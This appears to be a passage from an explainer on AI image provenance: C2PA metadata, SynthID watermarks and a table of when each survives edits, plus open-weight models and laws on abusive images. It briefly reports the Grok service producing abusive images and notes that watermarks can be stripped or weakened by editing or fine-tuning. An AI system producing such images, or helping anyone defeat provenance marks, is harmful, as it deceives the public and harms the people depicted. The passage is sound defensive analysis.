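Some deceptive pictures will get through any filter, and many were harmless until someone attached a false story to them. OpenAI uses two kinds of provenance marks, which are meant to show afterwards where a picture came from.

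One safeguard is metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard. The generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of which tool made the picture and when. The record includes a hash of the image, so anyone can check whether the image or the record has changed since it was signed. The record can hold a lot of information, but it is stored alongside the pixels in the file. As The Next Web points out, platforms routinely strip it, and it doesn't survive screenshots or re-encoding.

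The second is an invisible watermark, a pattern of slight changes to the pixels that a matching detector can find. Images 2.0 already had one, which OpenAI used alongside internal tools to identify its own pictures. With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID across ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. A screenshot usually keeps the watermark because it copies the pixels. Google designed SynthID to survive common changes such as cropping, filters and compression, but heavy editing can destroy it.

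| What happens to the picture | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone passes on the original file | Survives | Survives |
| A platform strips the metadata | Lost | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone crops or compresses it | Often lost or no longer valid | Usually survives |
| Someone edits it heavily | Often lost or no longer valid | May be lost |

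Wired ran the fake picture of Maduro through Google's detector, which found a SynthID watermark, good evidence that a Google model had made or edited the image. By then the picture had spread widely, and most people who saw it never ran a check.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence. Suppose half the pictures in some collection are AI-generated, and a detector finds a mark in 60% of those. A picture without a mark is then AI-generated with probability

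$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

That is lower than the original 50%, but it is far from proof that the picture is real. A mark doesn't prove deception either, since someone may have used an AI tool only to brighten a genuine photograph.

### Models that anyone can run

Most of these safeguards assume that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without an account that the developer could suspend. The developer can supply a prompt filter, an output check and a watermarking step, but these are often separate programs that users can leave out.

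The choice of training data is harder to undo because it shapes the model's weights. But further training on a small set of pictures can add what was left out, just as it can add an artist's style or a person's face. Some researchers build a watermark into the network itself, which makes the watermark harder to remove, though further training may still weaken it.

Open models also have benefits. Most of the experiments on composition in earlier sections needed access to a network's weights or attention maps, and independent safety tests often do too. Open weights limit what a developer can do about abuse, but keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that its developer will act. Grok was a closed service, and xAI could have blocked those requests from the start.

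### Laws on abusive images

The United States and the European Union have both passed laws that address deceptive or abusive images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

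That duty took effect only in May 2026, four months after the Grok episode. The act also punishes people for publishing images, not for generating them, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint, and that platforms will remove lawful pictures to be safe. This objection is serious because the act has few safeguards against false complaints.

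Since December 2, 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems for generating child abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Unlike a takedown rule, the ban can stop a company from selling such an app in Europe before anyone becomes a victim. It will be harder to enforce against anonymous developers abroad, or against someone who runs an open model at home.
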